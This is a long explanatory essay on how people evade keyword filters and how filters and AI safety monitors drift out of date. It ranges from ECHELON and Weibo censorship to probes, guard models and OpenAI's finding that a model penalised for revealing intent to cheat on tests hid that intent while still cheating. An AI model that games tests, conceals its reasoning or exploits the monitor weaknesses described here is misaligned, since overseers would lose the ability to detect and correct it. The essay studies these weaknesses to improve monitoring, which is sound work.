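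CIPPIC, a Canadian internet-law clinic, wrote that Solomon's talks with Altman reportedly covered a procedure for Canadian experts to assess flagged conversations and decide whether the police should know. This would move part of the decision from the company to people who answer to the public and know the local services. It would also show private conversations to more strangers, and most of those conversations would come from users who were never going to hurt anyone.

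## Evasion: how the watched change what they say

People who suspect that someone is filtering their messages can change what they send in four main ways, each of which causes a different problem for the agency.

| Response | What people do | Effect on the filter | Cost to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Replace words that may be on the list | Recall falls | Readers have to understand the new words |
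| Changing channel | Send the message by another route | The message is no longer in the traffic | The new route may be slower or less convenient |
| Falling silent | Send nothing | There is no message to find | They can't coordinate |
| Flooding | Put listed words in many harmless messages | Precision falls and the review queue grows | It takes many people, and may draw attention to them |

Using code words evades only searches for content terms. If a man calls a bomb a cake on his own telephone, a search for an identifier, such as his phone number, will still find the call.

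When targets switch channels, the filter's recall may not change, because recall is measured only on the traffic the filter examines. A filter could flag every suspicious message on a link that its targets left a year ago. The agency would notice only that the hits had stopped, as they would have if the targets had fallen silent or given up their plans.

### Dolls and fields of study

Early in 1942 Velvalee Dickinson, a New York doll dealer, mailed five letters from different American cities to one address in Buenos Aires. The letters discussed dolls, but she was using a code from the Japanese naval attaché. The FBI's *The Case of the Treasonous Dolls* (2004) describes how wartime censors intercepted one of them, found it strange and passed it to the Bureau's cryptographers. The letter mentioned three "Old English dolls" at a "wonderful doll hospital", which the cryptographers thought might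 be three warships under repair in a west coast shipyard.

A word list is unlikely to have included "doll". The censor noticed the letter because the story as a whole was odd, although its words were ordinary. Investigators were also lucky that Dickinson had got the address wrong, because the post office returned letters to the women whose signatures she had forged. One of them gave hers to the FBI, and another suspected Dickinson, who had sold dolls to her.

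The September 11 plotters also used a prearranged code. According to the 9/11 Commission's *911 Report*, the lead hijacker, Mohamed Atta, and his contact Ramzi Binalshibh pretended to be students discussing their subjects in August 2001. They called the World Trade Center "architecture", the Pentagon "arts", the Capitol "law" and the White House "politics". Atta gave Binalshibh the date, 11/9, as a riddle about two branches, a slash and a lollipop.

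Investigators recovered the 9/11 plotters' coded messages after the attacks, and the 9/11 Commission doesn't report that any filter had examined them. The code therefore doesn't show how plotters defeat keyword filters, though people often cite it as an example. Plain language might not have given the plotters away either, since "Pentagon" occurs in a huge number of harmless messages.

### Bin Laden's satellite phone

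The best-known story about surveillance targets changing how they communicate concerns Osama bin Laden's satellite phone. The 9/11 Commission wrote that al-Qaeda's leaders stopped using "a particular means of communication" almost immediately after a leak to an American newspaper, which made it much harder for the NSA to intercept bin Laden's communications. The Washington Times (2005), the newspaper concerned, quoted the passage to dispute it.

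*Sarah Sanders is wrong* (Bergen, 2018) makes a good case against the claim that a newspaper story led bin Laden to stop using his satellite phone. Bergen, a journalist, dealt with bin Laden's associates when arranging an interview for CNN. In early 1997, a year and a half before the story, one of them told him that bin Laden generally avoided satellite phones because intelligence agencies could easily monitor them. Al-Qaeda's leaders had also followed the 1996 killing of the Chechen leader Dzhokhar Dudayev by a Russian missile that homed in on his satellite phone. On 20 August 1998, the day before the story appeared, the United States fired cruise missiles at bin Laden.

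An article in The Washington Times (2018) reported a third explanation, that CIA officials blamed a *Washington Post* story of 17 August. All three possible causes fall within five days, so the timing can't show which one made bin Laden stop using the phone. The missiles seem the most likely. An article from the Center for Public Integrity suggests that he knew the Americans could listen to his calls but may not have known that their satellites could locate him while he was logged on. Knowing about the eavesdropping had made him careful, but he had still lent the phone to subordinates. Learning that the phone could get him killed would have given him a much stronger reason to stop using it.

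According to the same article, written after the September 11 attacks, US intelligence said nobody had switched the phone on all year. But within al-Qaeda, Atta and Binalshibh kept in contact by phone, e-mail and instant messaging until the last days before the attacks. Atta forbade the hijackers to contact their families, but he apparently broke his own rule on 9 September by calling his father.

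### Flooding as protest

Programmers were trying to flood the NSA's filters before most people had heard of ECHELON. The text editor Emacs has a command called "spook" that adds random suspicious words to an outgoing e-mail. The Free Software Foundation's *spook.el* (1987), the program's source file, dates it to May 1987 and classifies it under "games". GNU's manual, *Mail Amusements*, describes the hope that agencies would have to give up if they received enough spurious material, and adds: "Whether or not this is true, it at least amuses some people."

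Others put trigger words in their e-mail signatures. In August 1998 someone forwarded The Village Voice's *Listening In* (1998), an article about ECHELON, to a mailing list for cryptography enthusiasts. The message ended with hundreds of words offered as "bait for eavesdropping government computers". They began with explosives and assassination and later included Bugs Bunny, quiche and sardines.

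The largest attempt was "Jam Echelon Day" on 21 October 1999. The call, circulated on the Information Security News mailing list, asked everyone to send at least one e-mail containing at least 50 keywords. The words didn't have to form sentences, because the organisers believed ECHELON's computers looked only for words.

In principle, a flood of protest e-mails needn't be enormous to add greatly to analysts' work. The system Studeman described in 1992 forwarded about 1,000 items every half hour, or 48,000 a day. If 100,000 protest e-mails had all met such a system's criteria in one day, they would have roughly tripled analysts' load for that day.

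But each of those conditions was doubtful. The words in an e-mail matter only if an agency intercepts it, and US defence officials told Loeb (1999, *Critics Questioning NSA Reading Habits*) that NSA had nowhere near the computing power or staff to collect every message. A Spanish activist quoted in the newsletter lambda (1999) doubted that anyone was intercepting e-mails between Barcelona and Madrid, and pointed out that the English keywords seemed better suited to finding American militias.

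The messages were also easy to recognise. In a statement that lambda printed, Campbell said NSA would certainly notice the repeated strings of keywords but could dismiss an advertised attack as noise without processing it. Real plotters don't mention 50 weapons and agencies in one e-mail, so a crude limit on the number of matches allowed would have removed most of the flood. lambda also quoted an NSA fact sheet about a method that sorted text using examples instead of keywords, though that doesn't show that NSA was using it on intercepted e-mail.

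No public evidence shows that flooding ever hindered an agency. The Los Angeles Times' *Protesters Give Cyber-Spies an E-Earful* reported that nobody could count the e-mails and that NSA wouldn't comment. In a message on the Interesting People mailing list, some supporters called jamming the system "likely unattainable" but defended the day as a protest. It did fairly well as a protest, since it got ECHELON into major newspapers. *NSA line eater*, an entry in the hacker slang dictionary the Jargon File, treats the monitoring as probably a myth, while a later version treats it as fact. Both versions call the flooding "probably futile".

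Overloading a filter is still a sound idea. Spam raised the BND's hits to 37 million in 2010, though the spammers weren't trying to hinder anyone. The spam was also much more varied than a published list of 50 words.

A few believable lies can also waste more of an agency's time than many keywords. In *FBI's Bias for Keywords*, Difundo summarises a case that The Intercept reported. Trolls impersonating Johnetta Elzie, a Black Lives Matter activist, posted that she planned to violently disrupt the Republican convention in Cleveland. A company that scanned social media for the FBI had already recommended monitoring her, and agents visited her parents to discourage her from going. The trolls deceived the people who acted on the hit, which the people who sent the 50-word e-mails never tried to do.

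### Homophones on Weibo

The best evidence about substitution comes from China, where millions of people deal with keyword censorship every day. Many of them use homophones, words that sound alike. Language Log's *"Grass Mud Horse" and other homophonic puns threatened with extinction* explains the most famous example. The Chinese for "grass mud horse" sounds like an obscene insult, so users made it the name of a mythical animal resembling an alpaca, which readers understood as a rude gesture at the censors.

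In *Tweeting Under Pressure*, Chen, Zhang and Wilson followed about 280,000 politically active users of Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter, for 44 days in 2013. They collected 36.5 million posts, then checked every two weeks to see which had disappeared. Weibo's error messages gave the reason a post was missing, so the researchers could distinguish censorship from spam removal and users' own deletions. Weibo had censored 1 per cent of the posts overall, but 82 per cent of those on one topic.

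Eleven of the 37 trending Weibo topics in the study included altered words, such as "crown prince" for Xi Jinping. On censored topics, their use rose rapidly within hours of the censorship starting, and some users adopted them even earlier. That timing is good evidence that people were responding to the filter. But some altered words were only insults, such as "Black Cross" for the Red Cross, which users wrote on topics that Weibo did not censor.

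Chen and colleagues also found more activity on censored topics and concluded that censorship didn't stifle discussion. That conclusion is less convincing, because a scandal may attract both more discussion and more censorship. The discussion might have been even larger without the deletions.

Strangers can work out a homophone, unlike Dickinson's doll code, so the homophone can spread quickly. But a censor can work it out too and add it to the list, and users then need another one.

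In October 2024 the Chinese authorities announced a campaign against irregular language online. The notice, translated in Language Log's *PRC cyberspace authorities fight against bad memes and distorted pronunciation*, covered distorting the sound, form or meaning of words, inventing online jargon and misusing obscure expressions. The stated aim was to protect children and standard Chinese. Many users blamed the censors and the platforms, according to China Digital Times. A platform that punishes odd spelling can catch new evasions, but it will also catch many ordinary jokes.

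Language models should make such disguises less useful, since they can draw on context and sound as well as spelling, but the gain has been uneven so far. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026), a benchmark of coded language in Chinese online reviews, cites 2025 research in which models struggled with sound-based substitutions and often relied on ones they had memorised. Newer models are probably better, but a new pun is still harder for them than one in their training data.

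### Measuring how badly a word fits

If a plotter replaces a suspicious word with an innocent one, the new word may fit the sentence badly. Fong, Roussinov and Skillicorn tried to measure that misfit in *Detecting Word Substitutions in Text* (2008).

Anyone choosing a code word faces a dilemma, because a word that gets past a human reader may be caught by software, and vice versa. Al-Qaeda at one time used "wedding" for "attack". A human reader might not notice, because weddings also happen at a set time and place and require guests to turn up. But "wedding" is much rarer than "attack", and software might detect the difference in frequency. A plotter worried about software could instead choose a word about as common as "attack", such as "complex". "The complex will be tomorrow" has normal word frequencies but makes no sense to a person.

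The researchers concentrated on replacement words of similar frequency. Their simplest measure, "sentence oddity", uses the number of web pages that a search engine finds for a set of words in any order:

sentence oddity = pages containing the other words ÷ pages containing all the words

If a word belongs in its sentence, removing it from the search shouldn't raise the number of matching pages much. For "we expect that the attack will happen tonight", Yahoo found 2.42 million pages with all the words and 5.78 million without "attack". The ratio of the two counts, called the oddity, is 2.4. Replacing "attack" with "campaign" cut the matches for all the words to 1.63 million and raised the oddity to 3.5.

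Another measure of fit counts how often an exact short phrase occurs. "Attack will happen" occurred 9,260 times and "campaign will happen" 132 times. A different measure replaces the word with a more general one. Replacing "attack" with "operation" made the sentence less common, as expected when a precise word is already right, while replacing "campaign" with "race" made the sentence more common. Pointwise mutual information compares how often a word and a neighbouring phrase occur together with how often each occurs overall.

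For the main test, the researchers took 1,714 sentences from the e-mails of Enron, the energy company, and copied each one, replacing the first noun with the next most frequent noun. "Please let me know if you have this information" became "please let me know if you have this men". They trained a decision tree, which sorts sentences by a series of yes-or-no tests on their scores, and tried it on sentences they had held back from training.

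| Measure, on Enron e-mails | Altered sentences detected | Ordinary sentences wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence oddity | 51% | 21% |
| Sentence oddity, improved version | 72% | 23% |
| Phrase to the right of the word | 84% | 52% |
| Pointwise mutual information | 49% | 24% |
| All measures together | 95% | 11% |

Each measure is poor alone, but they fail on different sentences, so combining them works much better than using any one. On more formal prose from 1961, the combination detected 84 per cent and wrongly flagged 16 per cent.

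An 11 per cent false-positive rate is far too high for a rare target, so Fong and colleagues suggest judging whole messages and flagging only those with at least three sentences that look altered. For ten-sentence messages and a 10 per cent false-positive rate per sentence, they put the false-positive rate per message at about 1.2 per cent.

That figure is too low. If each of ten ordinary sentences has an independent 10 per cent chance of a false flag, the chance of three or more flags is

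1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ − 45 × 0.1² × 0.9⁸ ≈ 7 per cent

The chance of four or more is about 1.3 per cent, so they may have counted from the wrong number. Even 7 per cent is probably too low, because a person who writes strangely in one sentence tends to do so in the next. The rule also lowers recall, since with 90 per cent detection per sentence it would miss about one in seven messages with exactly three substitutions.

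The larger weakness is that the test used replacement words a program had chosen by frequency alone, without regard to sense. Nobody tested the method on codes that people had designed to deceive. It would probably do well on "this men" and badly on "architecture" in a chat between supposed students, where each sentence is normal even though the conversation is fake. The running example has the same problem, since a campaign could plausibly happen tonight.

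A modern language model can estimate how likely a word is in its context without thousands of web searches. Similar ideas also help protect classifiers. *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2020) uses word frequencies to detect word swaps intended to make a classifier give the wrong answer.

Fong and colleagues also noticed that a watch list can be useful even when everyone knows about it. Guilty people have to react to the list, while innocent people mostly ignore it, so the reaction may be a clue. Encryption was once such a clue, because so few people used it that an encrypted message stood out. The clue disappears once innocent people do the same thing, as on Weibo, where people often alter words just as a joke.

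### How people who misuse AI respond

A coded telex works if the recipient knows the code, but someone who misuses a chatbot has to make the chatbot itself understand the request to get useful help. This limits disguise by substitution, because if the model can work out what the user means, a monitor of similar ability usually can too. The user can still make the request clearly and lie about its purpose, as the nephew could by claiming to work in a hospital.

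Users can also divide a task so that each part looks harmless, or change provider. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company was increasingly banning people who appeared to use several AI models. In one case, an influence operation, probably from Russia, returned after an earlier disruption and used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that such groups may use different models at different stages of their work, alongside ordinary websites and social media accounts.

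Splitting work across several companies' models is a serious problem for monitoring, because each company has only its own part of the conversation. A better classifier can't find evidence on a competitor's servers. Companies can share what they learn about banned groups, but a determined user can also run a downloadable model on a private computer, where no company monitors anything. A ban then moves the user to the private model, which may still be worthwhile if that model is less capable.

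When the people it monitors fall silent, an AI company loses much less than an intelligence agency does. If a criminal stops using the chatbot and finds no substitute, the company has achieved its aim, whereas an agency loses its source when a target stops talking, and the plot may continue.

Flooding could be more effective against AI companies than it was in 1999, because a language model can write thousands of different, believable messages without a telltale list of keywords. However, a company can limit how much each account sends and suspend accounts that take part, neither of which the NSA could do to the senders of protest e-mails.

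### Training against the monitor

An intelligence agency influenced the people it listened to, since arrests removed the careless and taught the others, but it couldn't control what they learned. The developer of an AI model has some control over what the model learns. If a monitor detects a coding agent cheating on its tests, the developer can retrain the agent to stop.

Penalising a model for what a monitor detects can make the monitor ineffective. In the 2025 study of a model that cheated on programming tasks, OpenAI's researchers also tried penalising the model when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The model learned to leave the intention out of its reasoning and kept cheating.

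A model can learn to hide its intentions without planning to deceive anyone, because training strengthens whatever earns a high reward. Suppose a developer gives an agent one point for passing its tests and cancels the point if a monitor flags the run. Assume for simplicity that cheating always passes the tests, that the monitor never flags honest work, and that hiding the intention cuts the monitor's detection rate from 95 to 60 per cent, the rates OpenAI found with and without access to the reasoning. Cheating openly then earns 0.05 points on average, and cheating while hiding the intention earns 0.4. Honest work earns more than 0.4 only on tasks where it succeeds more than 40 per cent of the time, so on harder tasks the penalty makes hidden cheating the best-rewarded option.

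A drop in flags could mean that the agent has stopped cheating or that it now cheats without leaving signs in its reasoning, just as an unused satellite phone could mean several things to NSA. As a precaution, the developer can train on evidence of the conduct itself, such as a separate check on whether the code works, and keep the monitor that uses the reasoning out of the reward. The monitor then remains an independent way to test whether training worked.

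This precaution means the developer gives up an easy source of training data in the cases where the monitor is most informative. It may also be incomplete, because training a model to write polite, reassuring answers could affect how it writes its reasoning, even if nobody penalises the reasoning directly. Still, the risk is much smaller than when the monitor's score is part of the reward.

### How much to keep secret

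Campbell reported in 1999 that agencies keep their interception methods secret because, they argue, targets who knew which methods worked would change how they communicate. The bin Laden story is weaker evidence for this than officials have suggested. Weibo is stronger evidence, because websites catalogued the blocked words and users adapted within hours. A published word list shows evaders exactly which words to avoid.

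But secrecy also makes it hard to correct mistakes and exaggerations. In 1999 an American Civil Liberties Union official told Loeb that ECHELON was a "black box". Europeans had read that NSA routinely intercepted all their e-mail, officials called such claims crazy, and the public had no way to check. NSA refused even the House intelligence committee chairman's request for internal documents about its compliance with surveillance law, claiming lawyer–client privilege.

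Congress responded by requiring NSA to report on its legal standards for interception. This was sensible, because a terrorist can't avoid a filter by reading the rules on whose messages an agency may keep. Publishing error rates doesn't help people evade a filter either. The public learned a great deal about the BND's search from the German reports of 37 million hits, which didn't reveal any selectors.

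AI companies can similarly publish which kinds of content they look for, how often their monitors are wrong and what happens to people they flag, while giving outside testers confidential access to thresholds and examples. They have less to lose from openness than an agency with a word list, at least when the content itself is dangerous. Someone who knows that a classifier detects instructions for making nerve agents still needs the instructions. Secrecy is also harder to maintain, because users learn something about the filter from every refusal, though not from a silent flag.

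When a monitor is meant to catch misbehaviour by the model, publishing the monitor's error rate does much less harm than using its scores as a reward. Models learn from public text, which may include descriptions of monitors, so some details are worth withholding. But a developer who kept every detail secret could still make the monitor unreliable by training the model against it.

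## Drift: how lists and classifiers go out of date

Drift occurs when the language, the traffic or the targets change while the filter stays the same. It can make a filter less accurate even when nobody is trying to evade it. For example, a word acquires a second meaning, people replace their phones, or customers who used to chat with a model start giving it whole programming jobs.

### Three changes that need no adversary

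Let x be what the filter examines, such as the text of a message, and let y be 1 for a message the filter is meant to catch (a target) and 0 for a harmless one. P(x) is the share of all traffic that looks like x. P(y = 1 | x) is the share of messages looking like x that are targets, and P(x | y = 1) is the share of targets that look like x.

In one kind of drift, the mix of traffic, P(x), changes, but the probability that a given message is relevant, P(y | x), doesn't. In the BND's spam wave, advertisements that happened to contain a listed word were as worthless in 2010 as in 2008, but many more of them arrived.

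A signal's meaning changes when P(y | x) changes. Before about 2013, "Isis" in an English e-mail usually meant an Egyptian goddess or the part of the Thames that runs through Oxford. Two years later it usually meant a terrorist organisation. For an agency interested in that organisation, the word had become better evidence, though most people who typed it were only discussing the news.

The target changes when the messages sought no longer look as they did when someone wrote the list, that is, when P(x | y = 1) changes. SIDtoday's *Targeting Terrorist Internet Traffic* (2004), an article in an internal NSA newsletter, observed that terrorists "often abandon accounts for new ones". Some do this to avoid surveillance, and others presumably because they forgot a password.

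These changes overlap, because P(x) × P(y | x) and P(y) × P(x | y) are two ways of writing the same joint probability. A change in the target usually also alters the mix of traffic or the meaning of a signal. It still helps to treat changes in the target separately, because a filter's recall depends only on what the sought messages look like, and its false-positive rate depends only on what the harmless ones look like. Staff notice when harmless traffic starts triggering the filter more often, because they see more useless hits, but they don't notice when the target changes and the filter misses messages it should have caught.

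### NSA's dictionaries fill up

In early 2006 NSA was running out of room for selectors, according to *DNI Collection* (Strauss, 2006), an article in the same newsletter by the deputy chief of the office that managed targeting. DNI, or digital network intelligence, means internet traffic. The dictionaries that filtered this traffic at collection sites could hold about 200,000 selectors, apparently at each site, and staff updated about 16,000 selectors on a typical day.

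Analysts and dictionary managers submitted and reviewed changes through a program called CADENCE. According to an NSA glossary entry in The Intercept's *sso dictionary relevant entries*, the program also kept a history of approved updates so officials could check whether the updates complied with the rules protecting Americans.

The dictionaries had recently reached 90 to 98 per cent of capacity, and analysts could add very few selectors without first deleting others. At 98 per cent, a dictionary had room for 4,000 more selectors. If a quarter of one day's updates had been additions, they would have filled that space.

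Strauss's office first sent out "no hit" reports, which listed selectors that had not picked out any traffic for further processing in more than three months. After "much negotiation", it got permission to give the departments that owned these selectors a date when it would start removing them. Strauss doesn't record what the negotiation was about, but an analyst who had spent weeks establishing a target's address would be reluctant to lose it.

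The office also worked with collection sites to create a separate counterterrorism dictionary. It started with 50,000 selectors, a quarter of the available capacity. Staff deleted those entries from the other dictionaries, which brought them down to about 70 per cent full. The long-term plan was to raise capacity to 500,000 selectors, which required new hardware and software at every collection site.

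### What three months of silence shows

A selector may return no hits because its owner has abandoned the account, because the owner rarely uses it, or because the traffic has moved to a cable that the site doesn't intercept. A "no hit" report looks the same in each case.

In a simple model, the targets most at risk of removal are those who use their accounts least. Suppose a target uses an account at random times, on average m times every three months, and the agency collects every use. The chance that it collects no use in a given three-month period is then e⁻ᵐ.

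| Average use of the account | m | Chance of no hit in three months |
|---|---|---|
| Once a week | 13 | 1 in 440,000 |
| Once a month | 3 | 5% |
| Once every three months | 1 | 37% |
| Once a year | 0.25 | 78% |

The removal rule almost never affects targets who communicate often, but at the first review it would remove more than three-quarters of the accounts used about once a year. A rarely used account can still be valuable. According to SIDtoday, one of NSA's top ten terrorist targets logged into MSN Messenger at a web café in Iraq on 14 February 2004. Analysts got an alert because NSA knew his login name, but he talked to nobody and had few contacts.

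An experimental system at Menwith Hill, a listening station in Yorkshire, then separated his connection from those of the 16 other people in the café by how his computer generated data packets. He had produced 107 sessions in eleven minutes. Staff went through them by hand and found four more accounts that NSA hadn't known about. If he had not logged in for three months before that day, a rule like the 2006 one would have marked his name for removal, and NSA might have missed all five accounts.

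The agency can't detect such losses by counting hits. Suppose a report lists 1,000 silent selectors, of which 900 are dead and 100 belong to targets who log in about once a year. If the agency deletes them all, the next day's hit count stays the same, because none of them was producing hits. Over the following year, about 63 of the 100 quiet targets will log in at least once, and no statistic will show that the filter missed them.

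The agency could find out fairly easily by deleting 900 of the silent selectors and leaving a random 100 running for another year. About six of the 100 would produce a hit, which would suggest that more than 50 of the deleted selectors would have produced one too.

The rule also did not remove the worst content terms. When a listed word comes into general use, it produces more hits than before, so it never appears in a "no hit" report. If an agency deletes only terms with no hits, noisy terms make up a growing share of its list.

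Still, NSA's dictionary had limited space. Once it was full, every dead account kept out a new lead, and a new lead is probably more useful on average than an account that has been silent for three months. The larger capacity was a better solution because it made room without discarding anything.

### Probes that fail on long prompts

AI companies' monitors have no 200,000-entry limit, but they drift too. One of the clearest cases involves prompt length. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts, set each probe's threshold using other short prompts, and then tested them on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens (the word fragments a model processes). They made these long prompts by adding whole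 collections of code to both harmless coding requests and attack requests.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over the prompt | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 13.6% |
| Attention, highest ten-token average | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
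| Attention, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |

The linear probes erred in opposite directions. A probe that averages over the whole prompt can miss a harmful request, because a request of 100 tokens makes up only one part in 9,000 of a 900,000-token prompt. A probe that uses the highest score anywhere in the prompt avoids this dilution, but a long prompt has more passages that could set off a false alarm. If each of n passages has an independent chance p of a false alarm, the prompt's chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches 1 as n grows.

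The attention probe also missed most long attacks, even though it gives some passages more weight than others. It flagged none of the long harmless prompts, so a team that looked only at false alarms would have thought the probe had improved.

Training on long prompts fixed the problem but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The probe that uses the highest ten-token average did nearly as well without long training examples, so better design can prevent some drift. Language models used as monitors can also have this problem. With written instructions, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed only 6 per cent of the long attacks, but the smaller Flash Lite missed 55 per cent. The long prompts were artificial and close to the maximum length Gemini accepted, so the errors on everyday traffic were probably less extreme.

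### A fixed threshold and ten times the false alarms

Suppose the earlier company's ten million conversations a day are all chats. Its best monitor wrongly flags 0.01 per cent of the harmless ones, or 1,000 a day, which its 20 reviewers can handle. Over the next year, three-quarters of the conversations become sessions with coding agents, which are longer and full of commands, passwords and error messages. With the same threshold, the monitor flags 0.13 per cent of harmless agent sessions, 13 times the rate for chats. The false-positive rate of DeepMind's moving-average probe rose by about the same factor on long prompts.

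false alarms per day = 10,000,000 × (0.25 × 0.0001 + 0.75 × 0.0013) = 250 + 9,750 = 10,000

If there are still ten dangerous conversations a day and the monitor still catches 95 per cent of them, precision falls from about one in 106 hits to one in 1,050. The 20 reviewers can read 1,200 hits a day, so they now leave 8,800 unread.

If the scores of harmless conversations follow a bell curve, raising them all by only 0.7 standard deviations produces the 13-fold increase. This is because the threshold is far out in the tail, where a small shift multiplies the number of conversations above it.

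The company could raise the threshold until the monitor produced 1,000 false alarms a day again. If harmful conversations follow a bell curve of the same width and their scores haven't changed, recall would fall from 95 to about 84 per cent for both chats and agent sessions. With a separate threshold for agents, recall would stay at 95 per cent for chats and fall to about 83 per cent for agent sessions. But if harmful agent sessions also score 0.7 standard deviations higher, the separate threshold would keep recall at 95 per cent for agent sessions too. The company can't tell whether they do without labelled examples of harmful agent sessions.

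Resetting a threshold can therefore restore a monitor's false-positive rate without restoring its ability to detect anything. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) gives an example from industrial sensors. Researchers used 2017 data to reset the threshold of an attack detector built on 2015 data. On 2019 data, its false-positive rate held up but its detection of attacks did not, although one of the 2019 test sets contained only a few attacks.

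### Chat monitors on agent transcripts

Some monitors have the opposite problem and almost stop flagging when the traffic changes. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models on 1,000 artificial agent transcripts. Guard models are classifiers that developers publish for others to use as monitors. People had checked the transcripts' labels, which marked 497 as unsafe. Qwen3-Guard, made for chat, flagged 0.4 per cent of the unsafe transcripts, or about two. Two versions of LlamaGuard flagged 3.8 and 30.9 per cent.

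Two guards made for agents caught 81 and 89 per cent of the unsafe transcripts. But half the transcripts in the test set were unsafe and both guards' precision was below 60 per cent, so each must have flagged more than half of the safe ones. No company could use either as its only monitor on ordinary traffic.

Besides handling longer text, the chat guards had to detect dangerous conduct rather than dangerous content. In one of the unsafe transcripts, a hidden instruction leads an agent to skip a check and post an unverified summary to a chat channel. The agent's actions are unsafe even if none of the words are harmful, so a new threshold or more examples of harmful chat would not have helped much.

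The way a company applies an old monitor to new traffic also adds errors. To test guard models on transcripts, *AgentDoG* (2026) split each transcript into turns, ran the guard on each turn, and counted the transcript as unsafe if the guard flagged any turn. With nine turns, the average in ATBench, a 1 per cent false-positive rate per turn becomes almost 9 per cent per transcript if the errors are independent. Checking turns separately also misses harms that depend on several turns together.

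Monitors can also have trouble when they move from judging whole transcripts to judging single actions. *StepGuard* (2026) found that AgentDoG's guard was better than the general model it was built on at judging complete transcripts, but worse at judging individual actions. To stop an agent from deleting a database, a company needs a monitor that can judge the action before it runs.

Written reasoning is another new kind of traffic. A model may describe how to hide a banned item from airport security in its reasoning, and then refuse to answer. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guard models on users' prompts, models' reasoning and final answers. It scored them by F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only if both are high. WildGuard's F1 fell from 86 per cent on prompts to 60 on reasoning, and the largest version of Qwen3Guard fell from 88 to 76. YuFeng-XGuard,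 the best guard on reasoning, fell only from 88 to 84.

F1 also depends on the base rate. A smaller share of the reasoning was unsafe, which by itself would lower the scores by perhaps two or three points. Three other language models supplied most of the labels, so some of the errors counted against the guards may be reasonable disagreements. Neither problem is likely to explain WildGuard's 27-point fall.

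### When the model changes underneath its monitor

A text classifier gives the same sentence the same score until somebody changes the classifier. An update to the monitored model can change a probe's score for that sentence even if the probe stays the same, because the probe works on the model's internal activations. In the notation above, x is now a set of activations, and P(y | x) changes because the model represents the same text differently.

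Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured how often this happens. Duan trained linear probes on two small open models, updated the models in up to 12 ways, and ran the unchanged probes on the new versions. The main measure was AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random example of what it should detect higher than a random harmless one; guessing gives 0.5.

Quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered AUC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9 per cent of cases. Fine-tuning, or further training on new examples, did so in 43 to 54 per cent of cases, depending on the method. It also pushed about one probe in seven below an AUC of 0.70, which Duan treats as unusable. Across all updates, probes for personal information were the most fragile, with large drops in 57 per cent of cases. Probes that separated unsafe requests from harmless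 look-alikes had large drops in 8 per cent.

A small fall in AUC can accompany a large practical loss. For probes that detect harmful prompts, the median fall in AUC was only 0.024, but at a fixed false-positive rate of 1 per cent, recall fell by a median of 10 percentage points.

The damage is often repairable because the update usually moves the information without destroying it. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, fitted a mathematical map from the new activations back to the old ones, then applied the old probe to the result. In a separate test, this repaired all 111 cases that needed it. Duan counted a case as repaired if it recovered half of the lost AUC, which is fairly generous, but the probes for personal information returned almost exactly to their original accuracy.

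Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, tried to make probes that would keep working on a different model. They describe each text by how similar its activations are to those for several hundred reference texts. Moving a probe to a new model only requires running the same reference texts through that model, with no new labels. On average, a probe moved this way kept at least 85 per cent of its advantage over guessing, so one with an AUC of 0.95 would drop to about 0.88. That may be good enough while a company trains a replacement, but some transfers did much worse.

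A company can't rely on its monitor's confidence scores to detect when the monitor has failed. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, added artificial noise to the numerical summaries of text that a toxicity classifier used. The classifier's AUC fell from at least 0.85 to about 0.5, but its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and it was highly confident in 72 per cent of its mistakes.

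The paper calls the noise tiny, equivalent to a rotation of about one degree. This seems wrong by the paper's own formula, which adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of 896 numbers. That makes the noise about 0.6 times as long as the summary, a rotation of roughly 30 degrees. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how easily a real update would break a classifier. The finding about confidence is more useful, because noise can push a score to the wrong side of the threshold and leave it at least as far away as before.

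### Keeping a monitor up to date

Companies have little agreed guidance on any of this. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reviews 87 papers and reports the views of more than 250 participants in workshops held in April and May 2025. It describes best practice as "nascent". Participants asked how to detect that a model had become stale and how often to re-evaluate it, and complained that they lacked reliable labelled data to compare results with. The report records opinions and doesn't measure how common each practice is among companies. The workshops came before the 2026 research on probes, but that research suggests these questions are still open.

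Retraining is the obvious remedy, and labels are usually its main cost. If a company retrains only on its reviewers' decisions about hits, the new classifier learns to avoid the old one's false positives but not to catch what the old one missed. Labelling a random sample of traffic doesn't solve this when the target is one in a million, so companies have to write or generate harmful examples, which may not resemble the real ones.

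A classifier can also supply its own labels. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) tested this on ten months of dated prompts, some of them jailbreaks. People labelled only the first month, and the detector retrained on its own decisions after that. It matched a detector trained on human labels for the whole period. But if a detector confidently misclassifies a new kind of attack, retraining on its own decisions will reinforce the mistake, so the researchers also built a second system that tests whether suspicious prompts produce harmful answers.

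Word lists and written rules need expiry dates more than they need retraining. Each entry would have an owner and an expiry date, and would lapse unless the owner gave a reason to keep it. Unlike NSA's rule, this would make someone reconsider noisy entries as well as silent ones. An analyst could still renew a silent but important account. A program such as CADENCE, which already kept a history of updates, could have sent the reminders.

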